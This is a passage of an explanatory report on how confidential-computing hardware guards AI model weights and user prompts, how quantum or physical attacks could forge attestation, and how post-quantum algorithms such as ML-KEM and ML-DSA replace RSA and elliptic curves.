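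AI services build their TEEs mainly from three products. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP each protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. NVIDIA's confidential computing extends the protection to the graphics chip.

### From power-on to a loaded model

Suppose the company in the earlier example runs its medical model on a rented server with an AMD processor. A small separate core on the same chip, the AMD Secure Processor, starts before the main cores. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes how permanent code in the chip checks the next piece of firmware before running it, and how that firmware then checks the rest. On an Intel server, one loader verifies a second, which verifies the TDX module, the program that manages the protected machines. All three makers sign this firmware with RSA.

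The secure processor then loads the virtual machine and hashes it. As *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains, it hashes the contents of each page of memory, usually four kilobytes, with SHA-384. It combines the result with the page's address, type and access permissions and the hash so far, then hashes all of that again. The final value is the measurement, which changes if any byte changes or if the same pages are loaded in a different order.

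The measurement covers the virtual machine's firmware, the core of its operating system and its start-up settings, but nothing the machine later loads from a disk or the network. The weights arrive later, so the measurement identifies the software that will receive them, not the weights. TDX also has registers that record software loaded after start-up. SEV-SNP has no equivalent, according to *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025).

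While the virtual machine runs, its data are unencrypted inside the processor. The memory controller encrypts them with AES before they go to the memory chips and decrypts them when they return. Each virtual machine has its own key.

To get the key for the weights, the program inside creates a new key pair and asks the secure processor for an attestation report. The request travels over a channel encrypted with AES-256, so the cloud operator's software can't read or change it. The report is about a kilobyte long and contains the measurement, firmware versions, security settings and 64 bytes chosen by the program, which fills them with a hash of its new public key and a random number from the key service. D'Onghia and Lioy point out that the random number stops an attacker from reusing a report made before the machine was compromised.

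The secure processor signs the report with ECDSA, the usual elliptic-curve signature method, on the P-384 curve, with 384-bit keys. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) describes how the key service can check where that signature comes from. An intermediate AMD key signs the certificate for the chip's key, and AMD's root key signs the certificate for the intermediate key. The intermediate and root keys are both 4,096-bit RSA.

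A valid signature shows only that the report came from a genuine AMD chip. The key service must still check that the measurement matches the expected value, reject machines in debugging mode and require recent firmware. If these checks pass, it encrypts the key for the weights with the program's new public key and sends the encrypted key to the program.

Intel divides the signing between two small protected programs on the server. One creates an attestation key and signs the reports with it. The other certifies that key with a second, processor-specific key, for which Intel issues a certificate. Intel uses ECDSA on the 256-bit curve P-256 at every level up to its root.

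The weights still have to reach the graphics chip. NVIDIA's H100 has its own attestation key, on the P-384 curve, and the virtual machine checks the chip's attestation report too. The virtual machine and the chip run an elliptic-curve key exchange and use AES-256 to encrypt the data they send each other. The table shows how a quantum computer would affect each step.

| Step | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | NVIDIA H100 | Against a large quantum computer |
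|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking firmware | RSA | RSA | RSA | Broken |
| Hashing the program | SHA-384 | SHA-384 | SHA-384 | Safe |
| Encrypting memory | AES-128 or AES-256 | AES-128 or AES-256 | None for the chip's own memory | AES-128 weakened but still impractical to break, AES-256 safe |
| Signing the report | ECDSA P-256 | ECDSA P-384 | ECDSA P-384 | Broken |
| Certifying the signing key | ECDSA P-256 | RSA-4096 | ECDSA P-384 | Broken |
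| Releasing the model's key | RSA or elliptic curves | RSA or elliptic curves | Not involved | Broken |
| Linking processor and graphics chip | Elliptic-curve exchange, then AES-256 | Elliptic-curve exchange, then AES-256 | Elliptic-curve exchange, then AES-256 | Broken, because the exchange exposes the AES key |

A secure SHA-384 measurement gives little protection if an attacker can sign attestation reports. The attacker can copy the company's expected measurement into a forged report without having to create a malicious program that matches it.

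### Passing off an ordinary computer as a TEE

Suppose an attacker has a copy of the encrypted weights and, some years from now, a large quantum computer. The attacker first needs a chip's public key. AMD's certificate service supplies it to anyone who gives the chip's identifier and firmware version, both of which normally appear in every report the chip signs. The attacker can then use Shor's algorithm to compute the private key from the public one.

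On an ordinary computer, the attacker creates a key pair, writes a report that contains the expected measurement and a hash of the new public key, and signs it with the chip's private key. The key service finds a valid signature, a genuine AMD certificate and the right measurement, so it encrypts the key that decrypts the model weights and sends it. The attacker's computer has no protected memory, so the attacker can read the key and decrypt the model.

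The same forgery could expose users' prompts, because a phone that checks attestation before sending a prompt would accept the fake server as a TEE. The attacker would also need to direct the phone's traffic to that server, which a dishonest cloud operator could do more easily than an outsider.

Other checks could still stop the theft. A key service might accept requests only from certain networks, or require a password as well as a report. Attestation itself doesn't help here, because a report contains no evidence of where the machine is, as Rezabek and colleagues stress. Apple's rule that some components must have two independent roots of trust would force the attacker to break two keys. This protects well against a thief who has extracted one maker's key, but much less well against a quantum computer if both roots use RSA or elliptic curves.

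### One chip's key or the maker's root key

AMD derives each chip's signing key from a secret fused into the chip and the firmware version. Breaking one key therefore lets an attacker forge reports only for that chip running that version, and the attacker would have to break a new key after each firmware update. However, AMD designed its service to supply certificates even for versions it has not yet released, so that customers can update without delay. An attacker could use such a certificate to compute the next signing key before the update arrives.

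Blocking a single chip would also be awkward. AMD's list of revoked certificates identifies each one by its issuer and serial number, but all of AMD's chip certificates have the serial number zero, so the list can't single one out. A key service would have to refuse the chip by its identifier instead. Some cloud providers use an alternative type of AMD key whose certificates leave out the identifier, so the service couldn't refuse their chips individually.

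Someone with AMD's root or intermediate private key could invent any number of chip identities, each with an apparently valid certificate for any firmware version. Blocking one identifier would be almost useless, because the attacker could make up another. The root key can also sign revocation lists. AMD limits the damage by using separate roots for its Milan, Genoa and Turin processors, so breaking one root would not compromise the other two families.

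A quantum computer could break a chip's P-384 key much faster than AMD's RSA-4096 root key. The machine that Babbush and colleagues describe needs 18 to 23 minutes to break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key. The number of steps grows roughly with the cube of the key length, so a P-384 key would take a little over an hour and about 1,800 logical qubits instead of 1,200. Gidney's design takes five days to break RSA-2048, so by the same scaling RSA-4096 would take about 40 days, with roughly twice as many logical qubits. An attacker could break about 900 chip keys in that time. One chip key is enough to steal a model, so an attacker with a single target would probably start with a chip.

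Intel's root key is on the same 256-bit curve as the keys below it, so it would take the same 18 to 23 minutes to break. An attacker would therefore have no reason to target only one chip.

### Decrypting a recorded key release

An attacker who recorded a genuine key release, as described in the previous section, doesn't need to forge anything. Attestation doesn't prevent this attack, because the key service sent the key to a real TEE running the right program.

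Such a recording might, for example, contain keys sent by Trustee, a widely used open-source key service. According to Savage, Trustee encrypts the keys it sends with RSA, and as of mid-2026 its TLS connections still needed a hybrid key exchange, which combines an elliptic-curve method with a post-quantum one. If the RSA key is 2048 bits long, an attacker would need about 20 minutes of quantum computing to break the TLS layer and five days to break the RSA layer inside it. Breaking the TLS layer would also let the attacker read the server's attestation report. The measurement in that report would help the attacker identify the program that received the key and decide whether to spend another five days on the RSA layer.

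The company can protect future key releases without buying new chips. The 64-byte field in the report holds only a hash, so it can represent a public key of any size, including the larger post-quantum keys. The program and the key service need new software, but the processor doesn't have to support the new key type. The report's signature would still be ECDSA, which is good enough until someone can forge it.

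The link between the processor and the graphics chip is another place where a dishonest cloud operator could record data, and perhaps a better one. Asad and colleagues explain that a device normally can't reach a virtual machine's private memory, so data pass through shared memory that the operator's software can see. With an H100, those data are encrypted, but the operator could copy the key exchange and everything that follows, including the weights. The operator then wouldn't need the stored file or the key service.

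Each graphics chip has its own connection, so a recording of the weights would take at least one quantum computation per chip to decrypt. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two terabytes of weights would need at least 25 chips and therefore at least 25 computations. At a little over an hour each, these would take between one and two days. Nobody has reported such recording, and two terabytes is a lot of data to copy unnoticed from inside a server. But the operator is in the best position to copy it, and the company is paying for a TEE to keep the operator out.

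### Why the memory keys hold

Shor's algorithm has to start from a public key, so it can't recover a memory encryption key, which has no public counterpart. In SEV-SNP, a hardware random number generator in the processor creates the key when the virtual machine starts. The key goes straight to the memory controller and never leaves the chip in readable form.

Intel (2026) describes a slightly different method, in which the chip derives a general memory key from a secret fused into it and a value that changes at each restart. Software can't read this key. For each TDX machine, the TDX module also sets up a key private to that machine in the encryption hardware. Neither company's system sends a memory key over a network in ordinary operation, so recorded network traffic contains nothing that Shor's algorithm could use to recover one.

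These keys have 128 or 256 bits depending on the chip generation, according to the makers' own tables. Savage lists AES-128 for both SEV-SNP and TDX, while Asad and colleagues give AES-256 for AMD's newer chips.

| Maker | 128-bit memory keys | 256-bit memory keys |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | EPYC 7003 (Milan) | EPYC 8004, 9004 (Genoa) and later |
| Intel | 3rd to 5th generation Xeon with TDX | Xeon 6 |

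The AMD row comes from an AMD feature list, and the Intel row from a support page that Intel last reviewed in February 2026. Savage's figure is therefore right for older servers, many of which are still in use, but out of date for new ones. Intel added 256-bit keys to its memory encryption specification in April 2021 (Intel, 2026), well before they appear in a TDX processor in its table.

Newer AMD chips may encrypt memory with either a 128-bit or a 256-bit key unless the customer sets a policy that requires AES-256 when the virtual machine starts. The policy matters mainly for customers who must follow the NSA's rules, since even a 128-bit key would withstand a quantum attack.

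Some Intel servers also detect changes to the encrypted memory. They store each block of data with a short check value computed using a secret key and a hash function from the SHA-3 family. Savage objects that the 256-bit version of SHA-3 is too short for the NSA's rules. The stored value is even shorter, at 28 or 29 bits, so a random change has about a one in 268 million chance of passing a 28-bit check. A quantum computer would not change that chance, because the attacker has to try each guess on the running machine.

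One way around the memory keys is to forge the maker's firmware signature. An attacker who controlled a server and could sign firmware in AMD's name could run altered code on the secure processor, which handles the memory keys. This would expose virtual machines that started afterwards. It wouldn't let the attacker decrypt memory recorded earlier, because each virtual machine gets a new random key and the old keys are gone.

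As a defence against this, Shen and Qin discuss deriving the chip's signing key from the firmware's contents as well as its version number. Altered firmware would then produce the wrong key, and its reports would fail the check. However, AMD would lose some flexibility, such as the ability to issue several firmware releases under one security version.

The other route is live migration, in which a cloud provider moves a running virtual machine to another server. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the source server encrypts the machine's memory with a separate 256-bit AES key, and helper programs on the two servers exchange the keys for the transfer. If they protect that exchange with elliptic curves, someone who recorded the whole migration could later use a quantum computer to decrypt everything that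 was in memory, including weights and prompts. The helper program was not ready for review when Google and Intel examined TDX in 2025, so this is a risk to remove from the design before the feature is widely used.

### Attestation keys taken without a quantum computer

Attackers can already forge attestation by stealing keys from chips. In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that requires physical access to a server. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (*TEE.fail*, 2026) built the equipment for under $1,000 from parts available second-hand. Earlier work had put the cost of a similar set-up at about $170,000.

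Researchers extracted an attestation key from an Intel server that had Intel's highest trust rating, "UpToDate". With that key they could sign any TDX report. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts the time needed at about 15 minutes and describes a forged report that verified at the highest level even though its measurements were nonsense.

The result also undermined NVIDIA's protection, although the researchers didn't extract a key from a graphics chip. They presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own. A front end for a language model then passed the check while running without a TEE. This worked because the forged Intel report attested to the program that was supposed to check the graphics chip.

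The result was narrower on AMD's newest processors, where Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys that belonged to a program inside a protected virtual machine. This exposes the program's secrets but not the chip's own attestation key. These chips have a feature that hides encrypted memory from the cloud operator's software, but not from someone with access to the hardware.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research doesn't change the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD took the same position and planned no firmware updates. Intel has also indicated that it can't fix the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. Longer keys wouldn't help either, because the attack exploits the way server processors apply AES to memory, without breaking AES. Intel's notice includes Xeon 6, which has 256-bit memory keys.

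In May 2026, AMD published a notice about the first stage of an attack on its Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. Shen and Qin carried out the attack entirely in software, with administrator access to the server. They extracted the secret from which the chip derives its signing keys, and could then forge reports for any firmware version. This is worse than a quantum attack on one chip certificate, which would yield the key for a single version.

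AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) calls the first stage a legacy attack and says that firmware has blocked it since 2021. AMD told Shen and Qin that its internal expert saw no need to act on the second stage, which extracts the secret, because an attacker would have to complete the first stage beforehand.

That answer is reasonable for a company protecting its own servers, but much less reassuring to a customer who rents a server and doesn't trust its owner. The customer has only the report as evidence, and a forged report can falsely list patched firmware. Shen and Qin limit their finding to Milan, so a key service could refuse Milan chips as a precaution and accept newer ones.

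### Which threat is greater today

In December 2026, ordinary attacks are a far greater danger to TEEs than quantum attacks. Anyone with $1,000, some skill and access to the right server can forge an Intel report, but nobody has a quantum computer that can do it. Swidowski and colleagues also found software flaws in TDX. One let the operator's software take over a protected machine completely, and four others leaked the TDX module's confidential memory. Intel has fixed all five, and Google found no evidence that anyone had exploited them against its customers.

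How much TEE.fail matters depends on who has physical access to the server. Chuang and colleagues are most concerned about networks that strangers can join with their own machines, where attestation is the only check on them. In a large cloud provider's data centre, an outsider would struggle to get near the hardware, but the provider's own staff could reach it. Asad and colleagues point out that TEE customers distrust the provider as the operator of the software but trust it not to attack the hardware.

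An attacker with a quantum computer could recover an attestation key from its public certificate, without any access to the server. Guards, locked racks and careful administrators would not prevent this, so companies that rely on physical security to make up for TEE.fail would lose that protection.

One proposed defence against physical attacks is also vulnerable to quantum computers. Rezabek and colleagues would combine the processor's report with evidence from a TPM, a separate security component that holds keys, to show that the machine is in a known provider's data centre. This would stop someone from impersonating a cloud server with a key extracted from a machine elsewhere. But today's TPMs also sign with RSA or elliptic curves, so a quantum attacker could forge both the report and the TPM's evidence. Savage includes TPMs' built-in keys among those that need replacing.

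The damage would also be harder to repair. After TEE.fail or the Milan attack, a key service can refuse the affected chip or product and still trust the maker's other chips. Intel could fix the flaws Google found by changing its software. But no patch can make an exposed root key secret again, so the maker would have to create a new one and persuade every key service and phone to stop trusting the old one. Even then, chips already in use would keep signing reports with elliptic curves unless the maker could give them a new signing method.

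These keys last so long that the quantum threat is more pressing than the current state of quantum hardware suggests. AMD's root certificates are valid for 25 years, so one issued in 2025 would last until 2050. On average, the experts surveyed by Mosca and Piani gave at least even odds that a code-breaking quantum computer would exist by 2040. A chip certificate is valid for only seven years, but AMD issues a new one on request, and the key it certifies changes only when the firmware version does.

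Attackers may not need a quantum computer to forge attestation. If Valsorda is right that the flaws Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December affect 256-bit elliptic curves, an attacker with ordinary computers might be able to compute Intel's root key. Intel would then have to replace the key years before anyone builds a large quantum computer.

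## The replacement algorithms

Post-quantum cryptography replaces RSA and elliptic curves with methods that run on ordinary computers but should resist quantum attack. NIST's *Announcing Issuance of Federal Information Processing Standards* (2024) made three of them official US standards: ML-KEM for key exchange, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures. NIST selected all three through a public process that opened in 2016 and drew 82 submissions. ML-KEM and ML-DSA hide a secret in equations that contain small errors, while SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions.

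### Equations with errors

The problem behind ML-KEM is learning with errors, which the computer scientist Oded Regev introduced in 2005. A toy version uses only remainders after division by 17.

The private key is a pair of numbers, s = (2, 5). To make a public key, the owner picks a random row, (3, 7), and computes 3 × 2 + 7 × 5 = 41, which leaves a remainder of 7. The owner adds an error of +1 and publishes the row with the value 8. A second row, (6, 1), gives 6 × 2 + 1 × 5 = 17, or a remainder of 0, and an error of −1 turns this into 16. The public key is therefore a pair of equations that are only nearly true:

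3a + 7b ≈ 8

6a + b ≈ 16

To send the bit 1, the sender adds the two rows to get u = (9, 8). The two values add up to 24, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 17. The sender then adds 8, which is about half of 17 and stands for the bit 1, to get v = 15. To send the bit 0, the sender skips adding 8, so v = 7.

The owner uses the private key to compute u·s = 9 × 2 + 8 × 5 = 58, which leaves a remainder of 7, and subtracts this from v. The result is 8 for the bit 1 and 0 for the bit 0, because the two errors happened to cancel. If the sender had used only the first row, the results would have been 9 and 1, still close enough to 8 and 0 for the owner to read the right bit. Decryption works as long as the sum of the errors is between −3 and 3.

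Without the errors, the equations would be 3a + 7b = 7 and 6a + b = 0, and anyone could find the secret with school algebra. The second equation gives b = −6a, and substituting that into the first gives −39a = 7. Since −39 is the same as 12 modulo 17, 12a = 7, so a = 2 and b = 5. The same steps with the published values, 8 and 16, give a = 14 and b = 0, which is far from the secret. An attacker could still try all nine combinations of errors between −1 and 1, but real keys have hundreds of errors. Solving a large system also means adding multiples of the equations together many times, which increases the errors until the answer can't be recovered.

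The toy example has another weakness. An eavesdropper can see that (9, 8) is the sum of the two public rows and subtract their values from v. A real method has to hide which combination of rows the sender used.

Cryptographers call these methods lattice cryptography because the problem can be described using a regular grid of points, or lattice. Suppose the owner publishes ten rows instead of two. Each possible secret gives ten exact values, which mark a point in ten-dimensional space. These points, repeated every 17 steps in each direction, form the lattice. The errors push the published values slightly off one lattice point, and an attacker who finds the nearest lattice point can work out the secret. This is easy in two dimensions, but the best known methods take exponentially longer as the number of dimensions grows into the hundreds.

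### ML-KEM

ML-KEM is a key-encapsulation mechanism, in which one computer publishes a key and another uses it to encrypt a random secret and send it back. NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism Standard* (2024) replaces the single numbers in the toy example with polynomials that have 256 coefficients, each a remainder after division by 3,329. When two polynomials are multiplied, X^256 counts as −1, which keeps the product at 256 coefficients. One equation between polynomials is therefore equivalent to 256 equations between numbers.

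The number of polynomials in the secret, called the module rank, sets the security level. It is 2 in ML-KEM-512, 3 in ML-KEM-768 and 4 in ML-KEM-1024. NIST rates the three as at least as hard to break as AES with 128-, 192- and 256-bit keys, respectively. The polynomial arithmetic is the same at every rank, so the same code or circuit can serve all three. NIST recommends ML-KEM-768 as the default, while the NSA's CNSA 2.0 suite requires ML-KEM-1024.

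When a phone connects to an AI server, the phone usually generates the keys. With ML-KEM-768, it expands a random 32-byte seed into a three-by-three matrix A of polynomials. It also picks three secret polynomials s and three error polynomials e, all with coefficients between −2 and 2. It computes t = As + e and sends the server t and the seed, 1,184 bytes in all. The server can rebuild A from the seed, so the phone doesn't have to send it.

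For encapsulation, the server picks 32 random bytes, m. It hashes m together with a hash of the phone's public key to get the shared key K and some further random-looking data. From those data it derives small polynomials y, e₁ and e₂, and computes

u = Aᵀy + e₁

v = tᵀy + e₂ + μ

Here Aᵀ and tᵀ are A and t with rows and columns swapped. The polynomial μ encodes m, with a coefficient of 0 for each 0 bit and 1,665 (about half of 3,329) for each 1 bit. As in the toy example, the server combines the public equations and adds the message. It also adds new errors, so an eavesdropper would have to solve another learning-with-errors problem to find which combination it used. The server rounds u and v to save space and sends them as a 1,088-byte ciphertext.

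To decapsulate, the phone subtracts sᵀu from v. The large terms cancel, leaving μ plus small errors, and the phone rounds each coefficient to 0 or 1,665 to recover m. It then hashes m as the server did and gets the same K, from which both sides derive their AES keys. The errors can add up to enough to flip a bit, but NIST puts the chance at about one in 2^165.

Before using K, the phone encrypts m again with the same derived data and checks that it gets the ciphertext it received. Without this check, an attacker could send slightly altered ciphertexts, observe which ones caused an error, and gradually work out s. If the check fails, the phone hashes the ciphertext together with a secret value and outputs the result instead of reporting an error. This output looks like any other key but is useless to the attacker.

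A key service can deliver the key for a model's weights in the same way. The program inside the TEE publishes an ML-KEM public key. The service uses it to encapsulate a shared key, then encrypts the weights' key with AES under that shared key.

### Structured and unstructured lattices

Polynomials save space. Written out as ordinary equations, the matrix in ML-KEM-768 would be a table of 768 by 768 numbers, or 589,824 in total. The nine polynomials determine all of them with 2,304 coefficients. Each polynomial fills a block of the table, in which every row is a shifted copy of the row above with some signs reversed. A lattice with this regularity is called structured. In an unstructured lattice, every number in the table is independent.

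FrodoKEM, which NIST didn't select, uses unstructured lattices. Żarski and colleagues benchmarked the version with the same security rating as ML-KEM-768. Its public key was 15,632 bytes, 13 times as large as ML-KEM-768's, and its faster variant took about 40 times as long per operation. Each operation still took only about half a millisecond, so FrodoKEM is practical for some uses. The argument for it is that an attacker may one day find a way to exploit the regularity of structured lattices.

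### ML-DSA

A signature must show that the signer knows the private key without revealing it. ML-DSA uses the same kind of key pair as ML-KEM, with a public matrix A, a secret s, errors e and a public value t = As + e. Apart from some compression, signing has four steps.

First, the signer picks a vector of random polynomials, y, with fairly small coefficients, computes Ay, and keeps only the leading digits of each coefficient of the result. These digits are the commitment. The signer then hashes the message together with the commitment to get the challenge c, a polynomial whose coefficients are mostly zero, and computes the response, z = y + cs. Finally, the signer checks whether z could reveal the secret and, if so, starts again with a new y.

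The signature consists mainly of c and z. To check it, the phone computes Az − ct. Since t = As + e, this equals Ay − ce, and ce is too small to change the leading digits of Ay. The phone therefore gets the same commitment as the signer, hashes it with the message, and accepts the signature if the result is c. A forger would need a z with small coefficients that fits the challenge, but can compute the challenge only after choosing a commitment.

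Single numbers can illustrate the retry step. Suppose the secret s lies between −2 and 2, y lies between −10 and 10, and the challenge is 1, so z = y + s. A z of 12 is possible only if s is 2, so publishing it would reveal the secret. If the signer publishes only values from −8 to 8 and retries otherwise, each of those values is equally likely whatever s is, and z reveals nothing about s. A real signature has to pass this test on more than a thousand coefficients, so signing takes about four or five attempts on average. The number of attempts varies, so signing times also vary from one signature to the next, as Żarski and colleagues found.

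A forger could try to recover s from t, which is a learning-with-errors problem, or to find a suitable z directly, which is a different lattice problem. Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026) points out that NIST's standard describes the second problem as "a nonstandard variant".

### Signatures made from hashes

Hash-based signatures rely on hash functions instead of lattices. To sign a digit from 0 to 15, the signer first picks a random secret, hashes it 15 times and publishes the result. To sign the digit 9, the signer then reveals the secret hashed nine times. Anyone can verify the signature by hashing that value six more times and comparing the result with the published one.

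A forger who has the signature for a 9 can't run the hash backwards to sign an 8, but can run it forwards once to sign a 10. To prevent this, the signer also signs a checksum that goes down whenever a digit goes up. Changing the 9 to a 10 would lower the checksum, and the forger would have to run the hash backwards to sign the lower checksum. A 256-bit fingerprint of a file has 64 of these digits, and the checksum has three. The signature contains one 32-byte value for each of the 67 digits, for a total of 2,144 bytes.

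Each of these keys can sign only once. If the signer used the same key for a 9 and then for a 3, a forger would have the value for 3 and could compute the value for every higher digit. The two signatures may also reveal low checksum values, and the forger could then combine the two signatures to sign a new message.

LMS and XMSS are similar methods that let one public key cover many signatures. In a typical set-up, the signer creates about a million one-time keys, hashes their public halves in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues for 20 levels until one value remains, which is the public key. Each signature includes the 20 neighbouring hashes that a device needs to compute the public key from the one-time key. These hashes add 640 bytes, bringing the signature to about 2.8 kilobytes.

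The signer must never use a one-time key twice, so it has to keep a reliable record of which keys it has used. Restoring a signing machine from last week's backup could compromise security by causing it to reuse keys. Żarski and colleagues consider LMS and XMSS suitable for signing firmware but not for general use. D'Onghia and Lioy explain that firmware is a good fit because only the company that signs it needs to keep the record, not the millions of devices that check it.

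SLH-DSA doesn't need a record of used keys. It has so many keys that it can pick one pseudorandomly for each message, and the keys that sign messages can each be used a few times safely. But its signatures are 7,856 to 49,856 bytes long, and the version with the smallest signatures takes between a tenth and a third of a second to sign on a desktop processor, depending on the implementation. A faster version signs in about 5.5 milliseconds but produces 17,088-byte signatures.

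D'Onghia and Lioy prefer hash-based signatures for firmware because researchers have studied hash functions for longer than lattices. According to Bureaucracy Times, the NSA's rules allow two hash-based schemes, LMS and XMSS, for signing software and firmware, but don't approve a third, SLH-DSA, for any use in national security systems.

### HQC and FN-DSA

ML-KEM and ML-DSA both use structured lattices, so a serious weakness in those lattices could affect key exchange and signatures at the same time. In March 2025, NIST chose HQC as a backup for key exchange because it uses different mathematics. HQC hides a message by flipping bits. The sender first spreads the message over many more bits with an error-correcting code, like the ones phones use to recover data from weak radio signals. The recipient's private key removes most of the errors, and the code corrects the rest. An attacker without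 the key faces far more flipped bits than any known method can correct.

HQC has larger public keys and ciphertexts than ML-KEM. At the security level of ML-KEM-768, HQC's public key is about 4,500 bytes and its ciphertext about 9,000. NIST didn't select Classic McEliece, another method based on error-correcting codes. Its ciphertext is only 156 bytes at that level, but its public key is over half a megabyte.

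The HQC standard is late. In March 2025, NIST expected a draft within about a year. Bureaucracy Times reports that *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) still lists it as under development in October 2026, and that NIST has no plans for any other key-exchange backup. For now, ML-KEM is the only finished NIST standard for post-quantum key exchange.

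The main advantage of FN-DSA, a signature method based on a design called Falcon, is its small signatures. Its public key describes a lattice, and its private key is a set of short vectors that make it easy to find lattice points near any given point. To sign a message, the signer hashes it to a target point and publishes a lattice point close to that target. The smaller version of FN-DSA has signatures of about 700 bytes, less than a third the size of the smallest ML-DSA signature.

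But signing is hard to implement. The signer must choose among the nearby points with carefully calculated probabilities, or the signatures will gradually reveal the private key. This takes high-precision floating-point arithmetic, which many small processors lack. In *FIPS 206 Status Update*, Perlner describes this arithmetic as a special challenge in writing the standard.

Kelly (2025) reports in *Quantum-Ready FN-DSA (FIPS 206) Nears Draft Approval from NIST* that the draft went to officials for approval on August 28, 2025. An October 2025 document from the IETF (2025), which sets technical standards for the internet, gave late 2026 or early 2027 as the expected publication date. Żarski and colleagues report that the standard was still not final on September 30, 2026. Some suppliers haven't waited for the final version. wolfSSL's *wolfCrypt Now Supports Native Falcon anticipating FN-DSA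 Standardization* announces Falcon support in the company's encryption library.

FN-DSA would be a poor backup for ML-DSA if someone found a general attack on structured lattices, because both rely on them. SLH-DSA is the better backup, and its standard is already finished. NIST is also evaluating other signature methods. Nine reached the third round in May 2026, and the designers of one withdrew it in July after an attack.

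### What the larger sizes cost

The table compares the new methods with X25519, a widely used elliptic-curve key exchange, and with ECDSA P-384, which AMD and NVIDIA use to sign their attestation reports. "Sending" means encapsulating a key or signing, and "receiving" means decapsulating a key or checking a signature.

| Method | Public key (bytes) | Ciphertext or signature (bytes) | Time for sending | Time for receiving |
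|---|---|---|---|---|
| X25519 | 32 | 32 | 0.68 ms in Java | 0.48 ms in Java |
| ML-KEM-768 | 1,184 | 1,088 | 0.012 ms, or 0.12 ms in Java | 0.013 ms, or 0.08 ms in Java |
| ML-KEM-1024 | 1,568 | 1,568 | 0.016 ms, or 0.19 ms in Java | 0.019 ms, or 0.12 ms in Java |
| ECDSA P-384 | 96 | 96 | About 2 ms in Java (estimate) | About 8 ms in Java (estimate) |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 | 0.05 ms | 0.02 ms |
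| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 | 3,309 | 0.09 ms | 0.04 ms |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 | 0.11 ms | 0.06 ms |
| FN-DSA-512 | 897 | 666 to 752 | Not measured | Not measured |
| SLH-DSA, smallest signatures | 32 | 7,856 | 113 to 343 ms | 0.15 to 0.33 ms |
| LMS and XMSS | 32 to 64 | 2,500 to 12,000 | Not measured | Not measured |

The measured times come from Żarski and colleagues, who used C code on a desktop processor except where the table says Java. They didn't time ECDSA, so the two ECDSA estimates are sums of the times for similar steps in a P-384 key exchange. Java's elliptic-curve code is unusually slow, so comparing its times with the C times for ML-DSA would make ML-DSA look much better than it is. The figures here come from the paper's table, but its text gives C times that are roughly two to three times longer. Even so, ML-KEM and ML-DSA are clearly fast enough for a busy server, and their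 main drawback is size.

ML-KEM-768 adds 2,272 bytes to a connection, about as much as the whole 2,160-byte TLS handshake that Blanco-Romero's team recorded. The phone's opening message no longer fits in one packet, which some firewalls and other network equipment may mishandle because they expect a single packet. Its other overhead is negligible.

Signatures add more data. Żarski and colleagues calculate that two ML-DSA-44 certificates and the server's signature total about 9.9 kilobytes, compared with roughly 350 bytes for ECDSA on a 256-bit curve. Sending them at ten megabits a second takes eight milliseconds, which a user waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer won't notice. With ML-DSA-87, the total is about 19 kilobytes. A server typically sends only about 14.6 kilobytes before it waits for the phone to confirm receipt, so the larger signatures can add a round trip to the start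 of a connection.

Chips need less space for keys than the table suggests. An ML-KEM private key takes up to 3,168 bytes, but the standard lets a device store a 64-byte seed and regenerate the key when needed. A chip that checks firmware can store a short hash of the maker's public key and read the full key from the firmware file.

Working memory is harder to save. The matrix in ML-DSA-87 has 56 polynomials and fills about 57 kilobytes at four bytes per coefficient. A small security core can generate one polynomial at a time, but it then has to repeat that work at every signing attempt. Attestation reports would also grow, because an ML-DSA-87 signature alone is almost four times as long as AMD's current 1,184-byte report. Checking an LMS or XMSS signature on firmware takes only about 500 hashes and very little memory, so a chip could do it with a simple hash circuit.

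## How far the replacement algorithms can be trusted

Nobody has proved that ML-KEM, ML-DSA or any other practical public-key method is secure. Cryptographers come to trust a method when many capable people have tried to break it and failed, and that trust is sometimes misplaced.

The best-known case is SIKE, a key-exchange candidate in NIST's competition that hid a secret in a series of maps between elliptic curves. Its public keys were only a few hundred bytes long. NIST moved it into a fourth round of evaluation in July 2022. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), broke SIKE completely in an hour on a laptop. SIKE's users had to publish a few extra points on their curves so that both sides would arrive at the same secret, and Castryck and Decru used a 1997 theorem to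 recover the secret from those points. The design behind SIKE had been public for 11 years. Ordinary elliptic-curve cryptography doesn't publish such points, so the attack doesn't affect it.

### HAWK and a shortened AES

AI has made it much cheaper to search for such weaknesses. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, one of the nine signature candidates in NIST's third round, and Anthropic published it in July 2026.

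HAWK's private key is a secret change of coordinates, and its public key describes the lattice of points with whole-number coordinates after that change. Mythos found a symmetry, a way of mapping HAWK's lattice onto itself, that no earlier attack had used. Researchers had already proved that such a symmetry would help an attacker, but they didn't know whether anyone could find one in HAWK.

The symmetry cuts HAWK's effective key size roughly in half. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to attack, and doubling the key size would have restored the lost security. But small size was the main reason to use HAWK, and its designers withdrew it within days.

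Human experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the symmetry. Mythos found it in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The person supervising it knew theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert on lattices, and mostly helped with project management. The main idea was nearly lost, because one of the two copies of the model looking into it dismissed it as infeasible before the other made it work.

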